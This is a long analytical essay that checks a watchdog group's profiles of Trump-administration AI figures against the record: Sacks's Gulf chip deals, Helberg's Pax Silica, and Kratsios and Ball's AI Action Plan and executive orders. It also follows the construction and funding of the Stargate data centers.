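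The public record shows that an investor close to the UAE's rulers gave the Trump family's company valuable business, that the chip agreement followed within weeks, and that Sacks was a leading negotiator. It contains no evidence that either deal was a condition of the other. Each was large enough to have taken months to arrange, and the administration had its own reasons to want Gulf money and customers for American technology. Clarke claims only that the deals were close in time, but places them side by side so that readers will infer a connection.

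Even if there was an exchange, the charge would be mainly against Trump, since Clarke does not claim that Sacks owned part of World Liberty or arranged the payment. Clarke says Sacks had a personal conflict because he invested in "the company that builds Nvidia chips", a description that fits the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Clarke does not say how large the investment was or when Sacks sold it. TSMC sells to most of the world's chip designers, so one Gulf order would have had a limited effect on its shares.

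Sacks defended the deal by arguing that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to China. He also argued that smuggling was a manageable risk because AI servers are enormous racks that an inspector can count. Counting would reveal missing hardware, but not whether a Chinese company was renting the chips over the internet.

The agreement set a maximum for chip exports, which still require licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 7% of the number Clarke gives. Clarke's July 2026 profile does not mention any reversal of the deal or give the number of chips delivered.

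### Chips for China

Clarke also writes that Sacks was "instrumental" in letting Nvidia and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sell AI chips to China, and calls this a stark reversal of policy under Biden and in Trump's first term. But Trump's second administration tightened Biden's limits before it loosened them. The Biden administration introduced broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with weaker models that complied, the last of them the H20. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

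Sacks publicly supported the July decision. He argued that keeping Nvidia out would give the whole Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading chip designer, which could use the revenue to catch up. Critics in both parties replied that computing power was China's main shortage in AI and that America should not relieve it. Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on how fast Huawei could have expanded without competition, which nobody knows.

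Clarke does not specify what Sacks did to bring about the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also lobbying Trump for it in person, and Trump announced the H200 decision himself. Sacks certainly helped make the case inside the White House, but "instrumental" implies that Trump would have decided otherwise without him, which is doubtful given Huang's lobbying.

According to Clarke, as of July 2026 China had blocked its companies from buying the chips. This weakens the arguments on both sides, because sales that were not happening could hardly have strengthened China's AI industry or kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia. The American policy was still a real change, because it left the Chinese government largely to decide whether the chips reach China.

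### Who sits on PCAST

Officials gave conflicting accounts of Sacks's role when he stopped being czar. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, a senior White House adviser said that he would keep his duties as czar. Within about a day, an administration official confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that he would not. Sacks told Bloomberg that as co-chair he could now make recommendations on technology in general as well as AI.

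Clarke's count of 12 AI executives and investors among the council's 13 members is only partly right. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) does list 13 members besides the co-chairs.

| Members | Company or field | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su, Michael Dell | Nvidia, AMD, Dell Technologies | Sell chips and servers for AI |
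| Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg | Google, Meta | Develop AI models |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle | Provides data centers for AI |
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Invests in AI companies |
| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Oklo, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Nuclear companies that could power data centers |
| Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg | Crypto and venture investing | Depends on their portfolios |
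| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Quantum physicist; no obvious connection |

Twelve of the 13 are indeed executives or investors. Eight of them have an obvious interest in AI, and the other four have an arguable one. DeWitte and Mumgaard would benefit if AI increases the demand for electricity, but so would any power station owner, and that is not an investment in AI. "At least eight" would have been a safer number than 12 and would still have supported Clarke's point. Friedberg also hosts the podcast *All-In* with Sacks, a connection Clarke does not mention.

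The council is also unusual by historical standards. *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American, compares it with earlier ones. Biden's council had 28 members, 19 of them academic researchers, and the one in Trump's first term had 13, seven of them academics. Apart from Trump's two, every council since 2001 had at least ten academics. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained that the new one included "not a single biologist". Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, was less surprised, noting that a council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities. The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump may still change the balance.

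The council is full of AI executives, which would be more worrying if it did more. Its subcommittees do most of the work and the staff of a federally funded research center largely prepare its reports, so Zuckerberg is unlikely to be drafting policy there. The council has also been slow to start. More than seven months after the White House published the list, AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026) announced that the council was about to hold its first meeting. On 6 November, just after the midterm elections, *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reported that the White House had cancelled a panel, probably that first meeting. The Washington Examiner also described the cancellation as a delay. Meanwhile, a separate White House AI task force had adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

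Neither Sacks nor the executives need PCAST to reach the president. Sacks reportedly helped talk Trump out of an AI order in May 2026, two months after leaving the White House staff. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told CBS that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". The day limit, disclosures and waivers all concerned his post as czar, but his influence evidently did not depend on that post.

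### Jacob Helberg's career and investments

From 2023 to 2025, Helberg was a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which makes AI-powered software and is a major defense contractor. In 2023 he co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting of legislators and technology executives that Palantir sponsors. Clarke names the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Cory Booker among its participants. Helberg raised money for the Democrat Pete Buttigieg's presidential campaign before becoming a Trump donor. The Senate confirmed him as Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs on 7 October 2025.

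The best example of a revolving door in the profile predates Trump's second term. While advising Palantir, Helberg sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member body that advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. Clarke dates this to 2023 and 2024, while the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg* gives a start date of 2022. He was giving Congress official advice about China while working for a company that profits from military competition with it. He also used his access to build support for the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its US operations or face a ban. His conduct deserved scrutiny, but it is weak evidence against Trump's AI policy, since the law was about a social media app and Biden signed it.

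Clarke's pages on think tanks are weaker. Helberg held positions at three think tanks, and Clarke lists what each received from defense contractors. The Center for a New American Security, for example, has received at least $8 million from contractors since 2019, including at least $225,000 from Palantir, or about 3%. But Clarke also writes that Helberg published no research in any of these roles, so it is hard to see what the contractors' money is supposed to have bought through him.

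Helberg's own finances are a more serious matter. His 2025 financial disclosure listed assets worth between $112 million and more than $426 million. The range is wide because officials report values in broad bands. The disclosure also covers the assets of his husband, Keith Rabois, a managing director at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. The Palantir stock that Helberg promised to sell was worth at most $250,000, about 0.2% of the lowest estimate of the total. According to Clarke, Helberg kept his interests in Khosla Ventures and in Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Both firms invest widely in AI, including in OpenAI.

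Helberg has since reported on his compliance, which Clarke does not mention. In the Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, a form on which a false statement is a crime, Helberg certified that he had completed every resignation and sale promised in the agreement he signed on 5 May 2025, and that his consulting company had stopped doing business. He also certified that he had no section 208 waiver and was staying out of matters that would directly and predictably affect his financial interests, and matters in which his husband's employer or a recent employer or client of his own was a party.

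These terms are stricter than the ones Sacks had, but they still have limits. The certificate is Helberg's own account, and it does not list the matters he has avoided. The rule about a spouse's employer applies when Khosla Ventures itself is involved. Companies that Khosla has only invested in fall under the rule on financial interests, which covers only "particular matters", such as a grant to one company or a regulation for one industry. Helberg's main project at the State Department is a broad program to strengthen the supply chains for AI, which would usually fall outside that rule even if it raised the value of half the companies in a venture capital fund.

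### Pax Silica

Helberg launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 as an alliance of countries that would cooperate on everything needed to build AI, from minerals and energy to semiconductors, and so depend less on China. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Clarke also mentions the Netherlands and the UAE, whose representatives attended the launch, and lists fifteen later signatories, including India, Germany and the European Union. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part but has not signed.

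In March 2026 Helberg announced the fund that is supposed to raise the initiative's $4 trillion from governments and private partners. The United States has pledged $250 million, so if the plan works, American taxpayers will supply about 0.006 percent of the money. Clarke names SoftBank, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and several governments as expected investors. But the target is larger than the annual economic output of most of the countries that signed, and Clarke reports no total for the partners' commitments.

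The UAE connects Helberg's program with Sacks's chip deal. Its government buys restricted American chips, belongs to the alliance meant to secure their supply and contributes money to the fund. Supporters can see this as a way to tie a rich country to American technology. These roles also give the UAE more leverage if Washington ever wants to refuse it chips.

Helberg made the case for the program in a friendly podcast interview with the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. In *Jacob Helberg on Pax Silica & the New Global Order*, Lonsdale summarizes Helberg's argument that the United States is moving from dependence on China to new partnerships, beginning with an agreement to build an "AI-native industrial hub" in the Philippines. Helberg contrasts this with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. He also responds to fears about job losses by saying that personal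 computers displaced 3.5 million jobs and created 19 million more. This is a fair example of new technology creating work, but one past case cannot show that AI will do the same.

Clarke objects to Pax Silica mainly because it is meant to help the United States win an AI race that the Revolving Door Project thinks is misguided. That is a disagreement about policy, and many people with no stake in Khosla Ventures want chip supplies that China cannot cut off. Possible conflicts of interest will matter more once the fund starts choosing projects. If it backs a company in which Khosla or Founders Fund has invested, Helberg may have to withdraw from the decision, and the public would need to know whether he did.

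## Michael Kratsios and Dean Ball: the writing of the AI Action Plan

The Revolving Door Project lists Michael Kratsios and Dean Ball mostly for what they wrote, whereas the main question about Sacks and Helberg was what they owned. Both Kratsios and Ball worked on the AI Action Plan, and writing a policy is about the most direct way to influence it. The plan is public, so this case is easier to check than most on the list, though it is harder to work out how much of the text each man is responsible for.

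### Kratsios's career

Kratsios started out working for the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. According to Clarke, he was chief financial officer of Thiel's Clarium Capital in 2014 and 2015 and later chief of staff at Thiel Capital. In 2017 he joined the first Trump administration, where he served as the government's chief technology officer. He promoted "light-touch" supervision of AI and led an effort to invest $140 million in university AI institutes. In July 2020 he became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. Between Trump's two terms he was managing director of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Its customers included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the US military.

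The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025. *Trump’s tech and science policy chief* (Mathews, 2025) covered his first speech in the job, in which he blamed a "regulatory regime opposed to innovation and development" for the lack of flying cars and high-speed trains. He also said America must "defend the vital work" of its scientists, less than an hour after the Education Department froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard.

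Clarke points out that Scale AI has won seven Defense Department contracts worth $12.3 million during Trump's second term. That is a small amount for a company that Mathews values at $14 billion, and Clarke does not claim that Kratsios had anything to do with the contracts.

The Tech Force, which Kratsios also led, is more relevant to the group's usual concerns. Clarke describes it as a program to place about 1,000 technologists from companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Palantir in federal agencies for two years each. The government needs engineers, but this program deliberately creates a revolving door, and someone who expects to return to Palantir after two years has a reason to favor the company.

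### Ball's career

Ball came to AI policy from think tanks. He started a newsletter about AI, *Hyperdimensional*, in January 2024 and became known for criticizing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to run safety tests and made them liable for harm. After the 2024 election he published a list of policies he wanted from the next administration. The list led to conversations with people joining the administration, including Kratsios, who offered him a job.

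Ball told the story to Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recorded just after Ball left the White House. Hiring him took months because Congress gives the science office a small and inflexible budget. Many of its staff, perhaps most, are affiliated with another part of the government, a nonprofit or a university. The Revolving Door Project does not look into this arrangement, although outside institutions that supply White House policy staff seem like an obvious subject for it.

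Ball served from April to August 2025. He told Labenz that he left because he and his wife were expecting their first child, because he was better at writing policy than at making agencies carry it out, and because he missed public criticism of his ideas. He said that no one had pushed him out and that he had no policy disagreement with the administration. He then returned to think tanks, including two on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Heritage Foundation.

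On 6 July 2026, Ball became head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He told Axios that he would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). His new boss, Jason Kwon, said they "won't always agree on everything".

Ball went from the White House to OpenAI in eleven months. The Revolving Door Project offers no evidence that he was discussing a job with the company while he was in government, though the public might reasonably wonder whether officials go easy on companies that could hire them later. Its profile of him instead lists $2.22 million that OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and $107,750 that it paid a California lobbying firm in 2024, though Ball did not work there in either period.

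### Who wrote the plan

Trump ordered the plan in January 2025, before Ball arrived, so the White House would have published some kind of AI plan without him. It released this one on 23 July. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the plan has 28 pages and more than 90 policy actions, and Sacks's podcast *All-In* and Helberg's Hill and Valley Forum hosted the launch.

Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser, signed the introduction. Ball did not sign it, but he did much of the writing. He calls himself the "primary staff drafter" on his website's *Biography* page. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him with "co-authorship", and the Revolving Door Project calls him the "primary author".

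Ball's own account is close to the group's. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was not the only author, but that the process was "largely conceived of and run by me". The White House normally sends a draft policy to every agency with a stake in it. Ball mostly showed agencies only the parts that concerned them, because he thought wider comment would have "squashed" a lot of good ideas. He could do this because the plan consists of nonbinding recommendations.

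The group also calls Ball the "primary architect" of two executive orders that Trump signed the same day. That claim is less certain, because Ball said the orders, which are binding, went through the traditional process. Other officials therefore had more chance to change them, even if he wrote the first drafts.

It is unclear how much of the plan Kratsios wrote. He recruited Ball, ran the office that produced the plan, put his name to it and stayed to carry it out. As the senior official, he is arguably more responsible for it than Ball is, regardless of who drafted it.

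### Regulation, permits, exports and government use

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by three officials, presents AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win. It tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years. It also says agencies that fund AI projects should consider a state's AI laws before giving it money, which puts pressure on states without preempting their laws. But the plan says Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws".

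For data centers, the AI Action Plan recommends more exemptions from environmental review, faster permits under the clean air and clean water laws, and the use of federal land. It also calls for stopping power plants from closing "prematurely", the policy on which the *AI First* report bases its estimate of excess deaths.

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the full text of their export policy. They want American companies to sell allies a complete package of chips, models and software. They also want to keep advanced chips away from adversaries, partly by checking the chips' location, and to restrict more of the components used in chipmaking machines. The profiles of Kratsios and Ball mention only the sales. The administration did not follow the restrictive part very closely, since it let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China in the same month.

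The recommendations on government use come closest to AI "embedded everywhere". The AI Action Plan recommends that every federal employee whose work could benefit have access to a frontier language model, and that the Pentagon automate workflows as quickly as it can. It also recommends that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and that officials remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. For American industry as a whole, the plan calls for a "try-first" culture for AI. The Revolving Door Project has described the administration's attitude accurately on this point.

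### What the profiles leave out

Some of the plan would surprise a reader who knew it only from the two profiles. The AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends that the Pentagon's advanced research agency lead a research program on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The program would also cover ways to control AI systems and make them harder to trick.

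The AI Action Plan calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. It also calls for the government to prepare for AI failures in critical services. It proposes a research hub at the Labor Department to study AI's effect on employment, and money to retrain people who lose their jobs.

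The biosecurity section is the strictest. It would require any institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The plan calls for enforcing these requirements rather than relying on "voluntary attestation". They are a form of regulation, although the group presents the plan as deregulation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI safeguards, praised the plan's provisions on oversight and risk but warned that those on state funding and "objective" models could deepen partisan divisions. Labenz, who did not vote for Trump, told listeners that Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, had endorsed the plan on the podcast.

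The Revolving Door Project could reply that recommendations are easy to make, and this reply has some merit. Trump signed three orders along with the plan, on data center permits, exports and ideological bias in the models that the government buys. He signed none that day on interpretability, testing or biosecurity. The industry's priorities became binding at once, while the safety measures depended on agencies choosing to follow the plan's recommendations.

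Still, the omission matters for judging Ball. He had the most control over the wording, and he restricted circulation to protect ideas that other officials might have removed. If interpretability research was one of those ideas, his influence made the plan safer, but no public record shows who proposed which section.

### What the companies asked for

About 10,000 people and organizations sent comments to the White House before it wrote the plan. Ball says he read many of them and met hundreds of people, possibly more than a thousand. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted their comments in March 2025, the month before Ball started. In its comment, ARI (2025) asked for regular government assessments of AI's biological and cyber risks. The final plan matches some of the main requests but not others.

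| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal protection from state AI laws | OpenAI | Pressure on states through funding, but no preemption |
| A secure right to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI | Nothing on copyright |
| Faster permits for data centers and energy projects | OpenAI, Anthropic | Exemptions from review, faster permits, federal land |
| Government tests for national security risks | Anthropic, ARI | Tests by CAISI, in partnership with developers |

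OpenAI got much of what it wanted on permits, exports and government use, but not on copyright and preemption, the two legal questions that mattered most to its business. Trump commented publicly on these questions, and Ball told Labenz that the president had leaned toward AI development on both. Any disappointment the companies felt did not last long.

ARI and Anthropic both wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, and the plan includes them, but this does not show that ARI controls the White House. The same caution should apply to any overlap with OpenAI's proposals. Ball had also published his own list of proposals before any of these submissions, and he advises anyone entering government to arrive with policy ideas "pretty well baked", since there is no time to develop them there.

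The industry was pleased with the plan. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, reproduces a White House collection of praise for it. The chip designer Arm welcomed the help for data centers and exports, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, welcomed faster permits. The collection would not have included complaints, but it does show which provisions companies valued.

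### Order 14318: permits for data centers

The first of Ball's two orders, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, along with the power lines, turbines and chip factories that serve them. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries selects it.

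The Commerce Department must offer qualifying projects financial support, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives. Agencies must look for ways to exempt the projects from full review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major actions. The Environmental Protection Agency must help speed up their permits by changing its pollution rules, and the Interior, Energy and Defense departments must look for land for them.

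One clause deserves more attention than the group gives it. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies must presume that they do not control the project, so the aid alone does not trigger an environmental review. A company building a $1 billion data center could therefore borrow $490 million from the government without the loan itself triggering a review. The clause bears on the group's worries about both public money and the environment, and it would have been better evidence for them than OpenAI's lobbying spending.

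But Biden had already offered federal sites for AI data centers, with conditions about clean power, in an order he signed six days before leaving office. Trump's order revoked that one.

Little of the construction so far can clearly be credited to the order. The Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, the day after Trump signed the order, so it must have started choosing them earlier. Companies began building many large data centers in 2026, but most build on private land, where state and local permits often matter more than federal ones. New York could halt permits for large data centers in July 2026 because the order binds only federal agencies. The Revolving Door Project does not name any data center that the order sped up.

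### Order 14320: selling American AI abroad

The other order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), created an export program at the Commerce Department. Groups of companies propose a package for a country or region. Each package must include chips and data center equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Commerce works with other agencies, including Kratsios's office, to choose packages, which the government can then support with loans, guarantees, investments and insurance against political risk.

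Few companies can supply all of that alone, so the design favors large firms and their partners. The Ball profile does not mention that the companies still have to obey export controls. Taxpayers could lose money if a foreign project backed by a loan guarantee fails.

Commerce began the program in October 2025 by asking companies how it should work. Sacks had negotiated the most prominent Gulf chip deal in May 2025, two months before the order, so that deal does not count as a result of the program. The Revolving Door Project reports no completed sale under the program, which as of late 2026 is mainly evidence of the administration's goals.

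### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Kratsios helped introduce the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI to speed up scientific research. Clarke describes it as an instruction to the Energy Department and its national laboratories to feed their data into AI models. The mission builds on the Action Plan, which called for better scientific datasets and automated laboratories.

In December 2025 the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Trump's order gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to show the system working on at least one scientific problem. These are early steps, and Clarke does not credit the mission with a discovery or identify any harm it has caused.

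It is an odd item for a list of villainous acts, because science is one of the uses of AI with the clearest public benefit. A better criticism would be that the administration has undermined the same goal elsewhere. The AI Action Plan says that predictions from AI "are of little use" unless scientists can also run more experiments. Yet in April 2025 Mathews reported a possible cut of nearly half to NASA's science budget, as well as the freeze on Harvard's grants. Kratsios did not explain how he would reconcile such measures with that goal.

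### Ball's disputes with the Pentagon

Ball is hard to fit into a list of people behind Trump's AI policy, because by 2026 he was one of the policy's better-known critics on the right. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. Ball told the New York Times, in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), that the Pentagon seemed to want to destroy Anthropic's "entire business", and called this "beyond the pale". Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that he also called the episode a "death rattle of the old republic". The Council on Foreign Relations recalled his point that the government had not put that label on any Chinese AI company.

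His criticism helped a competitor of OpenAI, and he made it three months before he announced his move to OpenAI. This is some evidence that he was not simply saying what his next employer wanted to hear.

The second dispute began in July 2026, days after Ball joined OpenAI, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close in performance to the best American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Ball wrote that such copying could not explain the model's performance. The two statements are compatible, but Ball gave the Chinese engineers more credit than his former boss did.

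Moonshot had made Kimi K3 open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball called this approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but added that he "might be fine" with open release at this level of risk. He also predicted that the administration would settle on creating regulatory risk for American companies that used Chinese models, and called this "their best strategy".

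Sacks asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to suit themselves. The question was reasonable because OpenAI sells access to its best models and would gain if businesses became afraid to use free Chinese ones. The Action Plan that Ball had drafted a year earlier also called for a "supportive environment" for open models. Ball answered that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". His first post could be read as a forecast, but calling something the best strategy sounds like advice.

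Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who oversees technology, was much ruder. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* reports that he called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot" and said there was a gap of about 40 points between Ball's IQ and what Ball thinks it is. Michael was objecting to Ball's claim that agencies, including the Pentagon, had sent a message to private companies by blocking staff from using Chinese AI. According to Webull, Michael replied that Congress had restricted only models from DeepSeek and High Flyer, through a law that allows waivers. If so, Ball overstated how far the restrictions went.

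A few weeks later, on 5 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project published Ball's profile. Under "Trump Admin Ties" it lists his work on the plan and his former colleagues, but omits his two public fights with the Pentagon. Ball is an author of the plan and still proud of it, but those fights make "ties" a misleading description of where he stood at the time.

### What Ball thinks about regulation

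The Revolving Door Project says only that Ball supports federal preemption of state AI laws and was "vehemently opposed" to SB 1047. This account of his views is accurate but incomplete. Labenz, who debated the bill with Ball and never fully agreed with him, remembers that Ball softened his criticism as legislators amended it.

Ball supports some oversight of AI. The plan he drafted recommends that the government test frontier models, and he advises METR, which evaluates AI models, and an institute that promotes outside audits of AI systems. He expects private organizations to develop many of the standards. Critics could fairly call this too trusting, because auditors would need access that companies have little reason to give unless someone requires it.

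Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that, after working at the White House, he did not know "tremendously more" than Labenz about what happens inside the leading laboratories. Ball was the main drafter of the national AI plan, so his account suggests that voluntary disclosure was not working very well in 2025.

In October 2026 Ball gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry accept this future because they think it "is inevitable", not because they think it is good. The Revolving Door Project opens its list with a similar fear, that AI is displacing human thought and labor. Ball shares some of that fear but has chosen to act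 on it from inside an AI company, OpenAI.

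## Sam Altman and Larry Ellison: data centers and government data

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which Dean Ball joined in July 2026. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing power. Neither man has run a federal office, though Ellison sits on PCAST. The Revolving Door Project lists them for their support of Trump, their access to him, and Stargate, the data center project their companies share.

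### What the $500 billion meant

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, with Altman, Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son beside him. The companies intended to invest $500 billion, none of it federal money, in American data centers for OpenAI over four years. TechRound lists the original backers as OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor that later used the Trump family's digital token to buy a stake in Binance. Elon Musk wrote that the backers "don't actually have the money", which Altman denied.

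Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had already begun in 2024, while Biden was president.

Stargate was also less of a single project than the announcement implied, and the name is now mostly a brand for contracts among several companies. According to heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, OpenAI and Oracle were apparently building Abilene and planning several more sites outside the joint venture, without SoftBank, although Altman called them all Stargate sites. Baxtel's *OpenAI* reports that Crusoe, an infrastructure company, put up eight buildings at Abilene on a campus owned by another company, Lancium, and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI.

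OpenAI's deal to buy computing from Oracle is worth more than $300 billion over five years, a sum that Converge Digest's *OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank unveil 5 new Stargate AI data center sites* misleadingly calls Oracle's "investment". Oracle has to raise money and build first, then recover the cost from OpenAI. The payments would average $60 billion a year. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Much of Stargate therefore depends on OpenAI growing very quickly or continuing to find investors.

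### What the companies have built

The research group Epoch AI tracks the sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April, with a total planned capacity of over 9 gigawatts, about as much power as New York City uses at its peak. Oracle will own the computer hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two, in Milam County and Lordstown. The table adds later news and a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI agreed in August to rent most of the space.

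| Site | Planned power | Expected completion | Latest reported state, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2026 | Operating and nearly complete (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | Late 2028 | Construction well underway (October) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Under construction, with energy delays (September) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | Under construction, no computers running (July) |
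| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Foundation work (April) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundation work (April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some land cleared (April) |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW for OpenAI | 2032 | Lease agreed (August) |

The Abilene site was running at about 0.3 gigawatts in April. By November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the power available to its computers at 0.824 gigawatts. Cooling and other equipment need additional power, so the site is probably close to its full 1.2 gigawatts.

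Total spending is harder to establish, but it is almost certainly well under half of the promised $500 billion, with about half of the four years gone. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the promised sum. The companies have also spent money on the unfinished sites, but much of a data center's cost is chips, which arrive late in construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects a cost of $32.5 billion for the Milam site, most of which was probably still unspent in July.

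The Revolving Door Project wrote in July that funding problems had "hobbled" Stargate. Faisal (2026) reports in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* that Oracle has since raised about $10 billion from new shares and $10 billion from debt. According to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026), the company announced on 20 November that it had all the money it needed to carry out its OpenAI contract. The funding means Oracle can build the data centers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI can pay for them.

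Power supply and politics have also become obstacles. In New Mexico, Oracle sent the developer a "force majeure" notice over energy delays, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. Companies use such notices when events outside their control disrupt a contract. Texas approved a plant with 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County site in November, after a two-month pause in such permits, Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter. After candidates who favor restrictions won the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

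The planned campus in the United Arab Emirates is the part of Stargate that depends most on Washington, which licenses the chip exports. Altman joined Trump's trip to the Gulf in May 2025, and the partners announced the project that month. Introl describes a first project of one gigawatt, out of five planned for the whole campus, that is expected to open in 2026. The partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. G42's license from November 2025 covers up to 35,000 chips, far too few for a one-gigawatt site, since a single building at Abilene holds 50,000.

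### Private money and public help

The Ohio campus has received the most federal help. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing land at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County to an affiliate of SB Energy, SoftBank's energy company. SB Energy promised to pay for faster cleanup of the contaminated site and for $4.2 billion of power lines. It may not need the federal land at first, though. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company's permit applications describe data centers on more than 1,000 acres of private property nearby.

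The campus also needs an enormous gas power plant. Forster describes the $33 billion for it as SB Energy's investment, while the Department of Energy lists $33.3 billion in "Japanese funding" under Trump's trade agreement with Japan, which is presumably the same money. E&E News' *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* reports that Japan is putting more than $100 billion into three energy projects under the deal. The Japanese government is financing its share through state-owned institutions, so this is largely Japanese public money. Trump obtained it in trade talks and directed it toward AI.

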